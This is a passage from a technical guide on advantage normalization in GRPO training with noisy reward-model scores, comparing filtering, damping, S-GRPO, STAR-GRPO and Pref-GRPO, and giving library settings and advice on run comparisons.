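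They also tried keeping all eight prompts but only the half of the attempts with the highest and lowest rewards. This reached 16.8%, compared with 23.6% for the prompt filter. Selecting extreme attempts widens the spread of a near-tied group without adding information about quality.

The size of the filter's benefit is uncertain, because different tables in the paper imply gains of 8.0, 10.7 and 16.0 points for what appears to be the same setup on Sokoban. The filter also leaves fewer responses to calculate gradients for, which shortened each training step by 26% to 41% in one set of runs.

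### When the filter drops the wrong groups

With GRPO on FrozenLake, the filter lowered the success rate by 3 points, and by 5 in a run with 32 prompts per batch. Wang and colleagues explain that the FrozenLake prompts had similar variances, so the filter discarded data almost at random. They suggest checking for this before training by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by the mean variance. This ratio was 0.33 in the FrozenLake run with the 5-point loss, and 1.16 and 1.29 in two Sokoban settings where the filter helped.

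The eight logged groups have a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio is above zero even when every group contains only noise, because a variance estimated from a few responses varies by chance. With normally distributed noise of equal strength, it is about 0.82 for groups of four and 0.53 for groups of eight. Only a ratio clearly above those values shows that the prompts really differ.

High variance can also come from noise. In FrozenLake experiments that varied how random the moves were, the filter kept its advantage up to 50% randomness but lost it at 80% to 100%. A reward model that is much noisier on some kinds of prompt would cause a similar problem, because the filter would tend to keep the noisiest prompts.

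The filter can also discard small but real differences. Suppose half the prompts in a batch have a score spread of 1, and the other half have a spread of 0.1 with noise of only 0.02. The narrow prompts hold 1% of the total variance, so a filter that keeps 90% of that variance drops all of them. Mean-only centering would give them a little weight, but with the filter the policy can't learn from them at all while the wide prompts remain wide. A threshold based on the noise would keep them, because their spread is five times the noise.

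### A larger constant in the divisor

Damping reduces the advantages of near-tied groups without a sharp cutoff. The simplest way is to replace the tiny $\epsilon$ in GRPO's divisor with a larger constant $c$. The table gives the advantage of the best response in each of the two running examples.

| Constant $c$ | Scores 2, 1, 0, −1 | Scores 0.53, 0.51, 0.49, 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
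| 0.1 | 1.23 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

When a group's spread is much larger than $c$, the formula gives nearly the usual GRPO advantages. When the spread is much smaller, the formula approximately subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides by $c$.

The constant $c$ has the same units as the scores, so a team that switches to a reward model with scores three times as large has to triple $c$ to get the same advantages. Setting $c$ to the standard deviation of the noise gives it a meaningful size. But a group of equally good responses then has a standard deviation close to $c$, so its advantages are still about half their usual size.

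### The weight with the smallest error

The noise model leads to a more precise correction. Each centered score $d_i$ is the sum of a centered quality $q_i$ and a centered noise term $e_i$. The goal is a weight $w$ that makes $w\,d_i$ as close as possible to $q_i$. Since $w\,d_i - q_i = w\,e_i - (1-w)\,q_i$, and quality and noise are independent, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\,d_i - q_i)^2\big] = \frac{G-1}{G}\Big[(1-w)^2 s^2 + w^2\tau^2\Big]$$

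Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the least-squares weight

$$w = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2}$$

which is the signal share. On the earlier prompt B, with $s = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.3$, the weight is 0.1. Ignoring the factor $(G-1)/G$, the squared error is 0.09 for the unweighted scores and 0.009 with the weight. Dropping the prompt entirely would give an error of 0.010, so when the signal share is this low, a filter is almost as accurate as the best weight.

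The true spread $s$ is unknown in a real run, but the observed variance $V$ estimates $s^2+\tau^2$. Substituting it gives

$$\hat w = \max\Big(0,\; 1-\frac{\tau^2}{V}\Big)$$

With $\tau = 0.3$, the group with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 has a variance of 1.25 and a weight of 0.93. Its advantages become 1.39, 0.46, −0.46 and −1.39. The group with scores from 0.47 to 0.53 has a variance of 0.0005, so its weight is 0 and it adds nothing to the policy gradient. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the variance removes a slight bias and raises the first group's weight to 0.95.

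The next table compares the methods on prompts A and B, with true spreads of 1 and 0.1 and noise of 0.3 on both. It assumes each prompt's exact variance is known.

| Scaling | Share of the total squared advantage that comes from quality |
|---|---|
| Group normalization | 51% |
| Constant of 0.1 in the divisor | 58% |
| Constant of 0.3 in the divisor | 67% |
| Mean-only centering | 85% |
| Least-squares weight on centered scores | 92% |

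The weighted scores are still in the reward model's units, so they need a constant multiplier or a batch-level divisor. A program should apply the weight to the centered scores without then dividing by the group's standard deviation, because that division would cancel any positive weight.

The weight changes gradually with the group's standard deviation. A group whose standard deviation is 1.2 times the noise gets a weight of 0.31, whereas a filter with its threshold at the noise level would leave that group's advantages at full size.

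This accuracy depends on knowing the noise for each kind of prompt. If the noise on prompt B were 2 instead of 0.3, the correct weights would still give a signal of 92%. A team that assumed 0.3 for both prompts would get 18%, worse than the 46% under group normalization.

The derivation assumes random noise, but the weight also suppresses a small systematic bias when nothing else separates the responses. If a reward model's slight bias toward length produces the scores 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47, the weight removes that bias. In a group with large quality differences, the weight leaves the same bias almost unchanged.

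### Right-or-wrong rewards that are sometimes wrong

*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar weight for 0/1 rewards. Its method, S-GRPO, is meant to address errors from verifiers that check only the final answer. Such verifiers can reward flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer and punish sound reasoning that ends with a slip. S-GRPO assumes that each reward has the same probability $p$ of being flipped.

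If a fraction $\bar r$ of a group's rewards are 1, the estimated fraction that should be 1 is $t = (\bar r - p)/(1-2p)$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. S-GRPO multiplies the usual normalized advantages by

$$w = (1-2p)\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{\bar r(1-\bar r)}}$$

For groups of eight, this gives the following weights.

| Responses marked right | $p$ = 10% | $p$ = 15% | $p$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
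| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |

The weight falls as the group becomes more lopsided, because a single success among eight responses is more likely to be an error. A false success also distorts the advantages more in a lopsided group. By the paper's formula, it changes them by a total of about 5.3 when it is the only response marked right, and by about 3.5 when it is one of four.

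S-GRPO's target is the true reward after normalization, while the weight $s^2/(s^2+\tau^2)$ is meant to estimate quality in the units of the scores. For real-valued scores, S-GRPO's target would lead to a weight of $\sqrt{s^2/(s^2+\tau^2)}$ on the normalized advantages, which is 0.96 on prompt A and 0.32 on prompt B. A typical advantage on B is then a third as large as on A. With the least-squares weight on centered scores, it is only about a thirtieth as large. Unlike S-GRPO's target, the least-squares target treats a small real difference in quality as small. With S-GRPO's target, quality accounts for 84% of the squared advantage over the two prompts.

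Shen and colleagues trained three models on 8,500 mathematics problems and measured average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 46.3% | 47.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 8.3% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 51.5% | 53.5% | 56.0% |

The Dr. GRPO figures for the two larger models come from other papers, so only the 1.5-billion-parameter model gives a direct comparison with that method. Each figure from the paper's own runs is an average over the three best checkpoints, and the error ranges show variation between those checkpoints, not between repeated runs.

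They also deliberately flipped some of the rewards. With 10% flipped, GRPO learned more slowly than S-GRPO. With 20% flipped, GRPO made no meaningful progress in its first 100 steps, while S-GRPO continued to learn. The paper gives these results only as curves.

S-GRPO's weight can hinder learning on hard problems. Suppose the verifier is accurate and the policy solves a problem 5% of the time. Among groups of eight that contain both right and wrong answers, about 83% have exactly one right answer. Setting the assumed flip rate to 15% gives every group with one right answer a weight of zero, so the policy loses most of its chances to learn from its rare successes.

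### Restoring the average instead of reducing the error

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, allow different rates for the two kinds of error. Let $a$ be the probability that a wrong response gets a reward of 1, and $b$ the probability that a right response gets 0. A response with true reward $r^*$ then has an expected reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = a + (1-a-b)\,r^*$$

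If $a$ is 10% and $b$ is 20%, a wrong response earns 0.1 on average and a right one earns 0.8, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that such errors lower the pass rate at which training with a KL penalty settles, because they weaken the reward signal but not the penalty.

Their method estimates the two error rates and corrects for them so that the gradient is right on average. For example, solving the equation for $r^*$ suggests replacing each reward by $(\tilde r - a)/(1-a-b)$, which turns 0 into −0.14 and 1 into 1.29 and restores the average gap of 1. Group normalization would cancel this replacement because it cancels any shift and rescaling of a group's rewards. A correction therefore has an effect under GRPO only if it also changes the divisor or acts after the division.

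Restoring the average has the opposite effect from damping. With flip rates of 20% in both directions, it multiplies reward differences by 1.67, while S-GRPO multiplies advantages by at most 0.6. Restoring the average removes a bias that would persist over many updates, but it enlarges the random error in each update.

El Mansouri and colleagues report gains of up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code over training on the same reward models without the correction. Their correction suits a reward model whose output the team converts into right-or-wrong verdicts. It offers little for real-valued scores with noise that averages zero, because that noise doesn't change the expected difference between two responses' scores.

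### Two scores for each response

In *STAR-GRPO*, Tian and colleagues turn the discrepancy between a response's two scores into a weight, which falls when the score used for training is much higher than the other. In their experiment on medical questions, with both scores between 0 and 1 and a difference of $D$ between them, the reliability is

$$w = \exp\big(-2\max(0,\; D/0.1 - 1.645)\big)$$

A response keeps full reliability until the training score exceeds the second score by 0.16. Its reliability is 0.49 at a difference of 0.2 and 0.07 at a difference of 0.3.

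Reliability has to be taken into account before normalization. Suppose seven responses score 0 and the eighth has a high score with a reliability of 0.1. Multiplying the ordinary GRPO advantages by the reliabilities would reduce the outlier's advantage from 2.65 to 0.26, but the other seven would each still have an advantage of −0.38 because the outlier raised the group mean. *STAR-GRPO* uses the reliabilities to estimate the group's center, which limits the outlier's advantage to 0.1 and the magnitude of each of the other advantages to 0.014.

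The method also replaces each group's standard deviation with a single scale for the whole batch, so a near-tied group gets small advantages even when its two sets of scores agree.

For the medical experiment, Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on scores that GPT-4o-mini gave using a checklist. A Gemini model gave the second score without the checklist, and a Claude model not used in training judged the results.

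| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Gap between the two | 0.294 | 0.232 |

STAR-GRPO improved the independent score although its training score was slightly lower, which suggests that it exploited the training judge less. The comparison doesn't show which part of the method helped, because STAR-GRPO had a second judge's scores, used a shared scale, capped the advantages and skipped groups with low reliability.

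In another experiment with paired scores, the policy and the reward model used different vocabularies, so the reward model misread the policy's output, and the policy could exploit this to earn high scores. The second, clean score came from correctly converted text. STAR-GRPO raised the clean score by 1.78 points, but a control that trained ordinary GRPO directly on the clean score raised it by 3.24, with much shorter responses. The size of the gap is uncertain because each method had one run and the two averaged the loss differently. Still, a team with a second score good enough to check the first should try training on it directly.

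### Turning scores into ranks

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues try to remove the "illusory advantage" of tiny score gaps by replacing each image's score with its win rate, the fraction of the other images in the group that it beats in a pairwise comparison:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}(i \text{ beats } j)$$

One argument for using win rates is that they spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 and so vary more within a group than clustered scores do. But the method still divides by the standard deviation. If the comparisons put eight images in a strict order, their win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.327. The advantages are therefore always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22, however small the differences in quality.

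For four responses, the same calculation gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Group normalization gives both running examples these same advantages, so ranking changes nothing in either. Leaving out the division would not help, because ranks from a strict order have the same spread in every group. Replacing the scores with ranks therefore removes the information needed to distinguish a near-tied group from an informative one.

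Ranking limits outliers but can magnify tiny differences among the other scores. Suppose one response scores 20 and the other seven score 0.06, 0.05 and so on down to 0. Group normalization gives the outlier an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. Ranking lowers the outlier's advantage to 1.53 but spreads the other seven from 1.09 to −1.53. Each 0.01 gap in score, which had almost no effect under group normalization, now changes the advantage by 0.44.

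### What explains the gains in image generation

Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with groups of eight images. They evaluated it on the existing benchmark GenEval and on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each image matches its prompt.

| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
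| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| The same scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 |

The second and third rows use the same reward model, so the difference between them isolates the effect of ranking. Ranking added 0.70 points on UniGenBench, which is 12% of the total gain of 5.84. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, and its tables list the original model at both 61.30 and 60.97, so a difference of 0.70 could be partly due to chance.

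The result is clearer for images, where converting the UnifiedReward scores to win rates substantially reduced the drift toward dark pictures. Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the key stabilizing factor. A likely explanation is that ranks ignore the size of the gaps between scores. An image that scores far above the rest because it is very dark gets no larger advantage than one that scores only slightly higher, so the policy gains less from extreme images. The improvement can't come from amplifying near-ties less, because ranking still gives near-tied groups their full weight.

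They also note that images deteriorated sooner in training with HPSv2, whose scores varied less within a group, than in training with UnifiedReward. But dividing by the standard deviation gives each group the same total squared advantage under either reward model, so HPSv2 may instead have had a preference that was easier to exploit.

The remaining 5.14 points came with the switch to UnifiedReward-Think, the pairwise reward model, which compares two images side by side and may be more accurate as a result. Each image also takes part in seven comparisons, so independent mistakes partly average out. Win rates derived from scores lack this benefit, because one wrong score affects all seven comparisons. When the researchers flipped 10% of the pairwise results during training, the trained model still reached 67.92 on UniGenBench.

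Pairwise comparisons need more computation. With groups of eight, scoring took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3, and with groups of 16 it took 22 seconds instead of 5. The experiments don't include a run with UnifiedReward scores and mean-only centering, which would be the easiest way to test whether dividing by the standard deviation caused the drift.

If a pairwise model chooses randomly between equally good images, its win rates can help identify tied groups. In a tied group of eight, the win rates have an average variance of 0.036, a third of the 0.107 that a strict order produces. Subtracting only the mean would preserve this difference and give the tied group a third of the squared advantage, whereas dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. If the model could also declare a tie and give both images half a win, a group of indistinguishable images would get zero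 advantage.

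## Changing the setting in a training run and checking the result

Most training libraries need only one changed line to switch off the division. Finding out whether the switch helped takes longer, because it also changes the average size of the advantages, and because two runs with identical settings seldom end at the same score. A reliable test has five steps:

1. Measure the score noise and the fraction of near-tied groups on the starting policy, and choose one alternative to group normalization.
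2. Find the option that changes the divisor and nothing else.
3. Multiply the scores by a constant, so that both settings begin with advantages of about the same average size.
4. Train each setting with several random seeds.
5. Compare the results with a judge that played no part in training.

### Where the libraries keep the option

TRL, verl and OpenRLHF all divide by the group's standard deviation when a run is set up as ordinary GRPO. The table below follows their documentation as of mid-2026: Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* for TRL, *训练配置参数与指标说明* (a list of training parameters and metrics) for verl, and the *RL Training Guide* for OpenRLHF.

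| Library | Option that controls the division | Default | What the "Dr. GRPO" setting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | `scale_rewards`: "group", "batch" or "none" | "group" | `loss_type="dr_grpo"` changes only the length term |
| verl | `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` | true | Three separate options: divisor, length term, KL loss |
| OpenRLHF | `--algo.advantage.estimator`: `group_norm` or `dr_grpo` | `gae`, which is PPO | The divisor; the guide mentions no change to the length term |

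Choosing `dr_grpo` therefore leaves the division by the standard deviation on in TRL but turns it off in OpenRLHF. Full Dr. GRPO in TRL requires both `loss_type="dr_grpo"` and `scale_rewards="none"`. The length term needs less attention than it used to, because TRL and verl now average the loss over tokens by default instead of dividing by each response's own length.

The Dr. GRPO recipe in verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* also turns off the KL loss, but runs on a learned reward model usually need that loss. A team testing the divisor should therefore change only `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo`.

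Setting names are also unreliable for batch-level scaling. In AReaL, another training library, the configuration called GRPO normalizes with the mean and standard deviation of the batch, so switching to Dr. GRPO means changing the mean from batch to group level as well as removing the divisor. In SWIFT, the GRPO setting computes the standard deviation from the original rewards, while the REINFORCE++ setting uses the centered rewards. A reward model's original scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and differences between these constants inflate a batch-wide divisor.

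In verl's source code, REINFORCE++ with a baseline subtracts the group mean, then normalizes over all the tokens in the batch, so long responses count for more. Suppose a batch holds two groups, one with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the other with scores of 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47, and the responses in each group have 400, 300, 200 and 100 tokens, in that order. The average centered score per token is then 0.255 instead of zero. Normalizing gives all four near-tied responses advantages between −0.30 and −0.38, whereas dividing by the batch standard deviation without subtracting this average would keep them within 0.04 of zero. The shift mainly adds variance, but it partly defeats the purpose of giving near-tied groups small advantages.

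OpenRLHF also limits raw rewards to the range from −10 to 10 before it computes advantages. This protects against outliers, but it would also give two responses scored 12 and 15 the same reward of 10.

### What published recipes state

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, describes training that does not divide advantages by their standard deviation. The training uses a token-level loss and verifiers for mathematics, code and general domains, and it drops groups whose rewards are all identical. The report justifies leaving out the division by citing the difficulty bias, not noise in the rewards. The tests by Li and colleagues support leaving it out for reward model scores, so they are a better citation than the Olmo recipe for a team training on such scores.

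*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) keeps the division by the standard deviation. It reports that this stage of training brought the model closer to human preferences, so the division was not used only on right-or-wrong tasks. Two other TRL options come from the later DeepSeek-V3.2 report, one that masks outdated responses with negative advantages and one that corrects the KL estimate. Neither changes the divisor, so a team that adopts them still has to choose it separately.

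Some recent work with graded rewards also keeps the division. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trains on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations in which each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. A language-model judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Each prompt gets eight responses, so if all eight meet the same criteria, a single mistake by the judge gives one of them an advantage of 2.65 or −2.65.

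According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, removing the division gives less weight to questions with only a few right answers among many wrong ones, although the policy may learn a lot from them. This drawback matters most when right answers are rare and the scores are accurate.

### Matching the size of the updates

Hugging Face warns that without scaling, the size of the updates depends on the raw rewards and on which prompts are in the batch. Multiplying the centered scores by a constant $c$ keeps this change in size out of the comparison. If $V_g$ is the variance of group $g$ and the log contains $N$ groups, the constant is

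$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{N} V_g}}$$

This gives mean-only centering the same average squared advantage as group normalization. In the earlier log of eight groups, the average variance is 0.243, so $c$ is 2.03. verl divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation, which makes its group-normalized advantages slightly smaller, so $c$ must be multiplied by $\sqrt{(G-1)/G}$ to match them. For these groups of four, $c$ is then 1.76.

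The right constant depends on how the size of the advantages is measured. In the same log, matching the average absolute advantage would take a constant of 2.38, while matching the average squared advantage takes 1.76, because squaring gives more weight to the groups whose scores vary most. One extra run with 2.38 shows whether the result depends on this choice.

In TRL, a team can set the constant multiplier through `reward_weights`, and in other libraries through a custom reward function. It can keep the multiplier in both configurations, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. The two configurations then differ in one option.

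The match holds only at the start, because advantages under mean-only centering shrink as responses become more alike. The constant should stay fixed so that the test includes the effect of this shrinkage.

### What the optimizer does to a constant factor

Adam cancels a constant factor in the gradient because it divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's size. Hou (2026) uses this property in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* to explain why training tolerates some kinds of reward error.

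Multiplying the advantages by a constant factor leaves Adam's step size unchanged only when the factor applies from the first update. Adam scales its steps using a running average of squared gradients, which covers roughly the last 1,000 updates with the default settings in TRL and verl. If a team resumes a run with its old optimizer state and the new advantages are half as large, the steps are about 52% of their former length after 100 updates and still only 69% after 1,000. Both settings should therefore start from the same checkpoint with a fresh optimizer state.

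Gradient-norm clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a limit, which is 1.0 by default in both libraries. If three batches produce gradients of length 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, Adam receives them at lengths 0.4, 0.8 and 1. If the advantages double, Adam receives them at 0.8, 1 and 1. Multiplying all advantages by a constant can therefore change the relative weight of the batches, although Adam would cancel the constant without clipping. Logging how often clipping occurs shows whether this happened.

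The KL coefficient $\beta$ can stay the same if the advantages are matched; otherwise it would have to change in proportion to them. TRL sets $\beta$ to zero by default, so a run on a learned reward model needs an explicit value. OpenRLHF can adjust its KL coefficient automatically to reach a target divergence, but leaving that on would give the two settings different penalties and hide part of the difference between them.

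None of these undoes a change in the prompts' relative weights, because Adam and clipping receive only the sum of the prompts' gradients. For example, if an informative group pushes a parameter by +1 and a near-tied group pushes it by −2 when both have full-sized advantages, the sum is −1. If mean-only centering reduces the near-tied group's weight to 2%, as in the running example, the sum is +0.96. Rescaling can change the size of either sum but not its sign. Adam rescales each parameter separately, so it could restore a near-tied prompt's influence on a parameter that no other prompt affects, but this is a minor exception because prompts share most of a language model's parameters. The KL penalty doesn't depend on the scores, so changing $\beta$ doesn't change the ratio between two prompts' advantages.

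### How many runs

Hou trained four variants of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model on GSM8K with 0/1 rewards, using groups of eight, 80 steps and two seeds per variant. The first variant replaced the division by length with a constant, and the second also removed the division by the standard deviation. Adding the changes one at a time is the right way to separate their effects. The third variant dropped the group baseline, and the fourth divided by the group's mean.

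The variants' average accuracies ranged from 0.497 to 0.537, while the two seeds of a single variant differed by between 0.002 and 0.018. Dr. GRPO scored highest, with 0.529 and 0.544 on its two seeds, against 0.526 for the standard method. The standard method was run only once, so Dr. GRPO's average lead of 0.011 is about what chance alone would produce. The full range of 0.040 is harder to explain by seed differences, but it includes variants that changed much more than the divisor.

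If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $s$, and each setting has $n$ runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. With $s = 0.01$, which is roughly what Hou's results suggest, two runs per setting give a standard error of 0.010 and eight give 0.005. A true gain of 0.01 needs eight runs per setting to equal two standard errors, and the measured gain would still fall below that threshold about half the time. A true gain of 0.04 would be clear with two runs per setting, since it is four standard errors.

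Results can vary much more between seeds when useful responses are rare. In another of Hou's experiments, the starting model answered only 0.23% of questions correctly, and two seeds ended at 0.089 and 0.013. Results also depend on when training stops. In the longer standard runs of 200 steps, one seed peaked at step 150 and then lost 3.3 points, while the other peaked on the last step. A team should decide before training which checkpoint it will compare.

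The forecasting study by Ye and colleagues is a good example of how to make the comparison. They evaluated every saved checkpoint, not just the last. They also compared the runs with and without the division only on questions for which both models gave a valid forecast, so that a difference in formatting errors would not be mistaken for a difference in forecast quality.

### What to log

The most direct measure of the division's effect is the share of squared advantage that comes from near-tied groups:

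$$\text{near-tied share} = \frac{\sum_{\text{near-tied groups}} \sum_i A_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all groups}} \sum_i A_i^2}$$

TRL's standard metrics don't include this share. `reward_std` covers the whole batch, and `frac_reward_zero_std` counts only groups whose scores are all identical, which are rare with a reward model. To compute the share, a team has to save each score with a label for its prompt.

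The log should also include average response length and the fraction of responses cut off at the limit, because a reward model's preference for length is the easiest small bias to detect. TRL logs both, but it logs the divergence from the reference model only when $\beta$ is above zero. The divergence is useful for comparing checkpoints that have moved equally far from the reference model, since a setting with larger steps can look better just because it has moved further.

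The final measure is quality according to a judge not used in training, because reusing the training reward can give misleading results. In some of Hou's runs, the training reward checked only the format of the answer, and an early version of the evaluation reused it. That evaluation gave an accuracy near 1.0 throughout, while the correct check later gave 0.260 and 0.225.

The evaluation also needs enough samples to rank the settings reliably. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a comparison whose ranking changed when the evaluation grew from 36 samples to 500. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 samples and 2.2 with 500.

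### Signs of failure

| Scaling | Sign in the logs | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Group normalization | The near-tied share grows, and the training score rises while the outside judge's score stays flat | The policy is learning small preferences of the reward model |
| Mean-only centering | One group supplies a large part of a batch's squared advantage | An outlying score |
| Mean-only centering | The policy stops moving while score spreads are still well above the noise | The KL penalty is too strong for the size of the advantages |
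| Batch-level scaling | The divisor falls toward the noise level, or jumps between batches | Most groups are near-tied, or the batches are too small |
| Filtering | Few groups remain, or most of them come from one kind of prompt | The threshold is too high, or scores on that kind of prompt are noisier |
| Damping | A kind of prompt gets almost no weight although people see clear differences between the responses | The noise estimate is too high or out of date |

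When the reward rises but evaluation scores fall, Verma recommends first checking the components of the reward and how the model's behavior has changed. These checks should also come before any change to the divisor.

### One decision, from measurements to setting

Suppose a team is training a chat assistant in verl with one reward model, groups of four and 128 prompts per batch. The team scores 300 groups from the starting policy, and the results have the same proportions as the earlier log of eight groups, with noise of 0.2, half the groups near-tied and an average variance of 0.243. Near-tied groups would contribute half of the total squared advantage under group normalization and 3% under mean-only centering.

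The team then checks two conditions that could make mean-only centering a bad choice. The noise is 0.17 on factual questions and 0.23 on creative writing, so a wide spread does not simply indicate a noisier kind of prompt. The largest centered score is 2.5, and its group would account for about 7% of a typical batch's squared advantage, which is tolerable. Batch-level scaling would also work at this batch size, but its divisor would shrink as the responses became more alike. The team therefore chooses mean-only centering with a fixed multiplier.

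The team multiplies all scores by 1.76 and sets `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` to false in half the runs. All runs use the same length term, KL loss and KL coefficient. Earlier runs suggest that the judge's win rate varies between seeds by about 1 percentage point, so with four runs per setting, the difference between settings has a standard error of 0.7 points. Before training, the team decides to switch to mean-only centering if its win rate at the final checkpoint is at least 1.4 points higher and the responses have not grown longer.

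Suppose the outside judge compares each trained model's responses with the starting model's on the same 2,000 prompts. It prefers the trained model's response in 61.4% of cases with group normalization and 63.6% with mean-only centering, a difference of 2.2 points, or about three standard errors. Average response lengths are 410 and 402 tokens, respectively. One additional run with the multiplier at 2.38 scores 63.2%, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on the exact size of the advantages, and the team switches to mean-only centering.

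If the difference had been 0.5 points, these runs could not have shown which setting was better. The team might still choose mean-only centering because of the smaller near-tied share, but it should record the change as a precaution, not a measured improvement.
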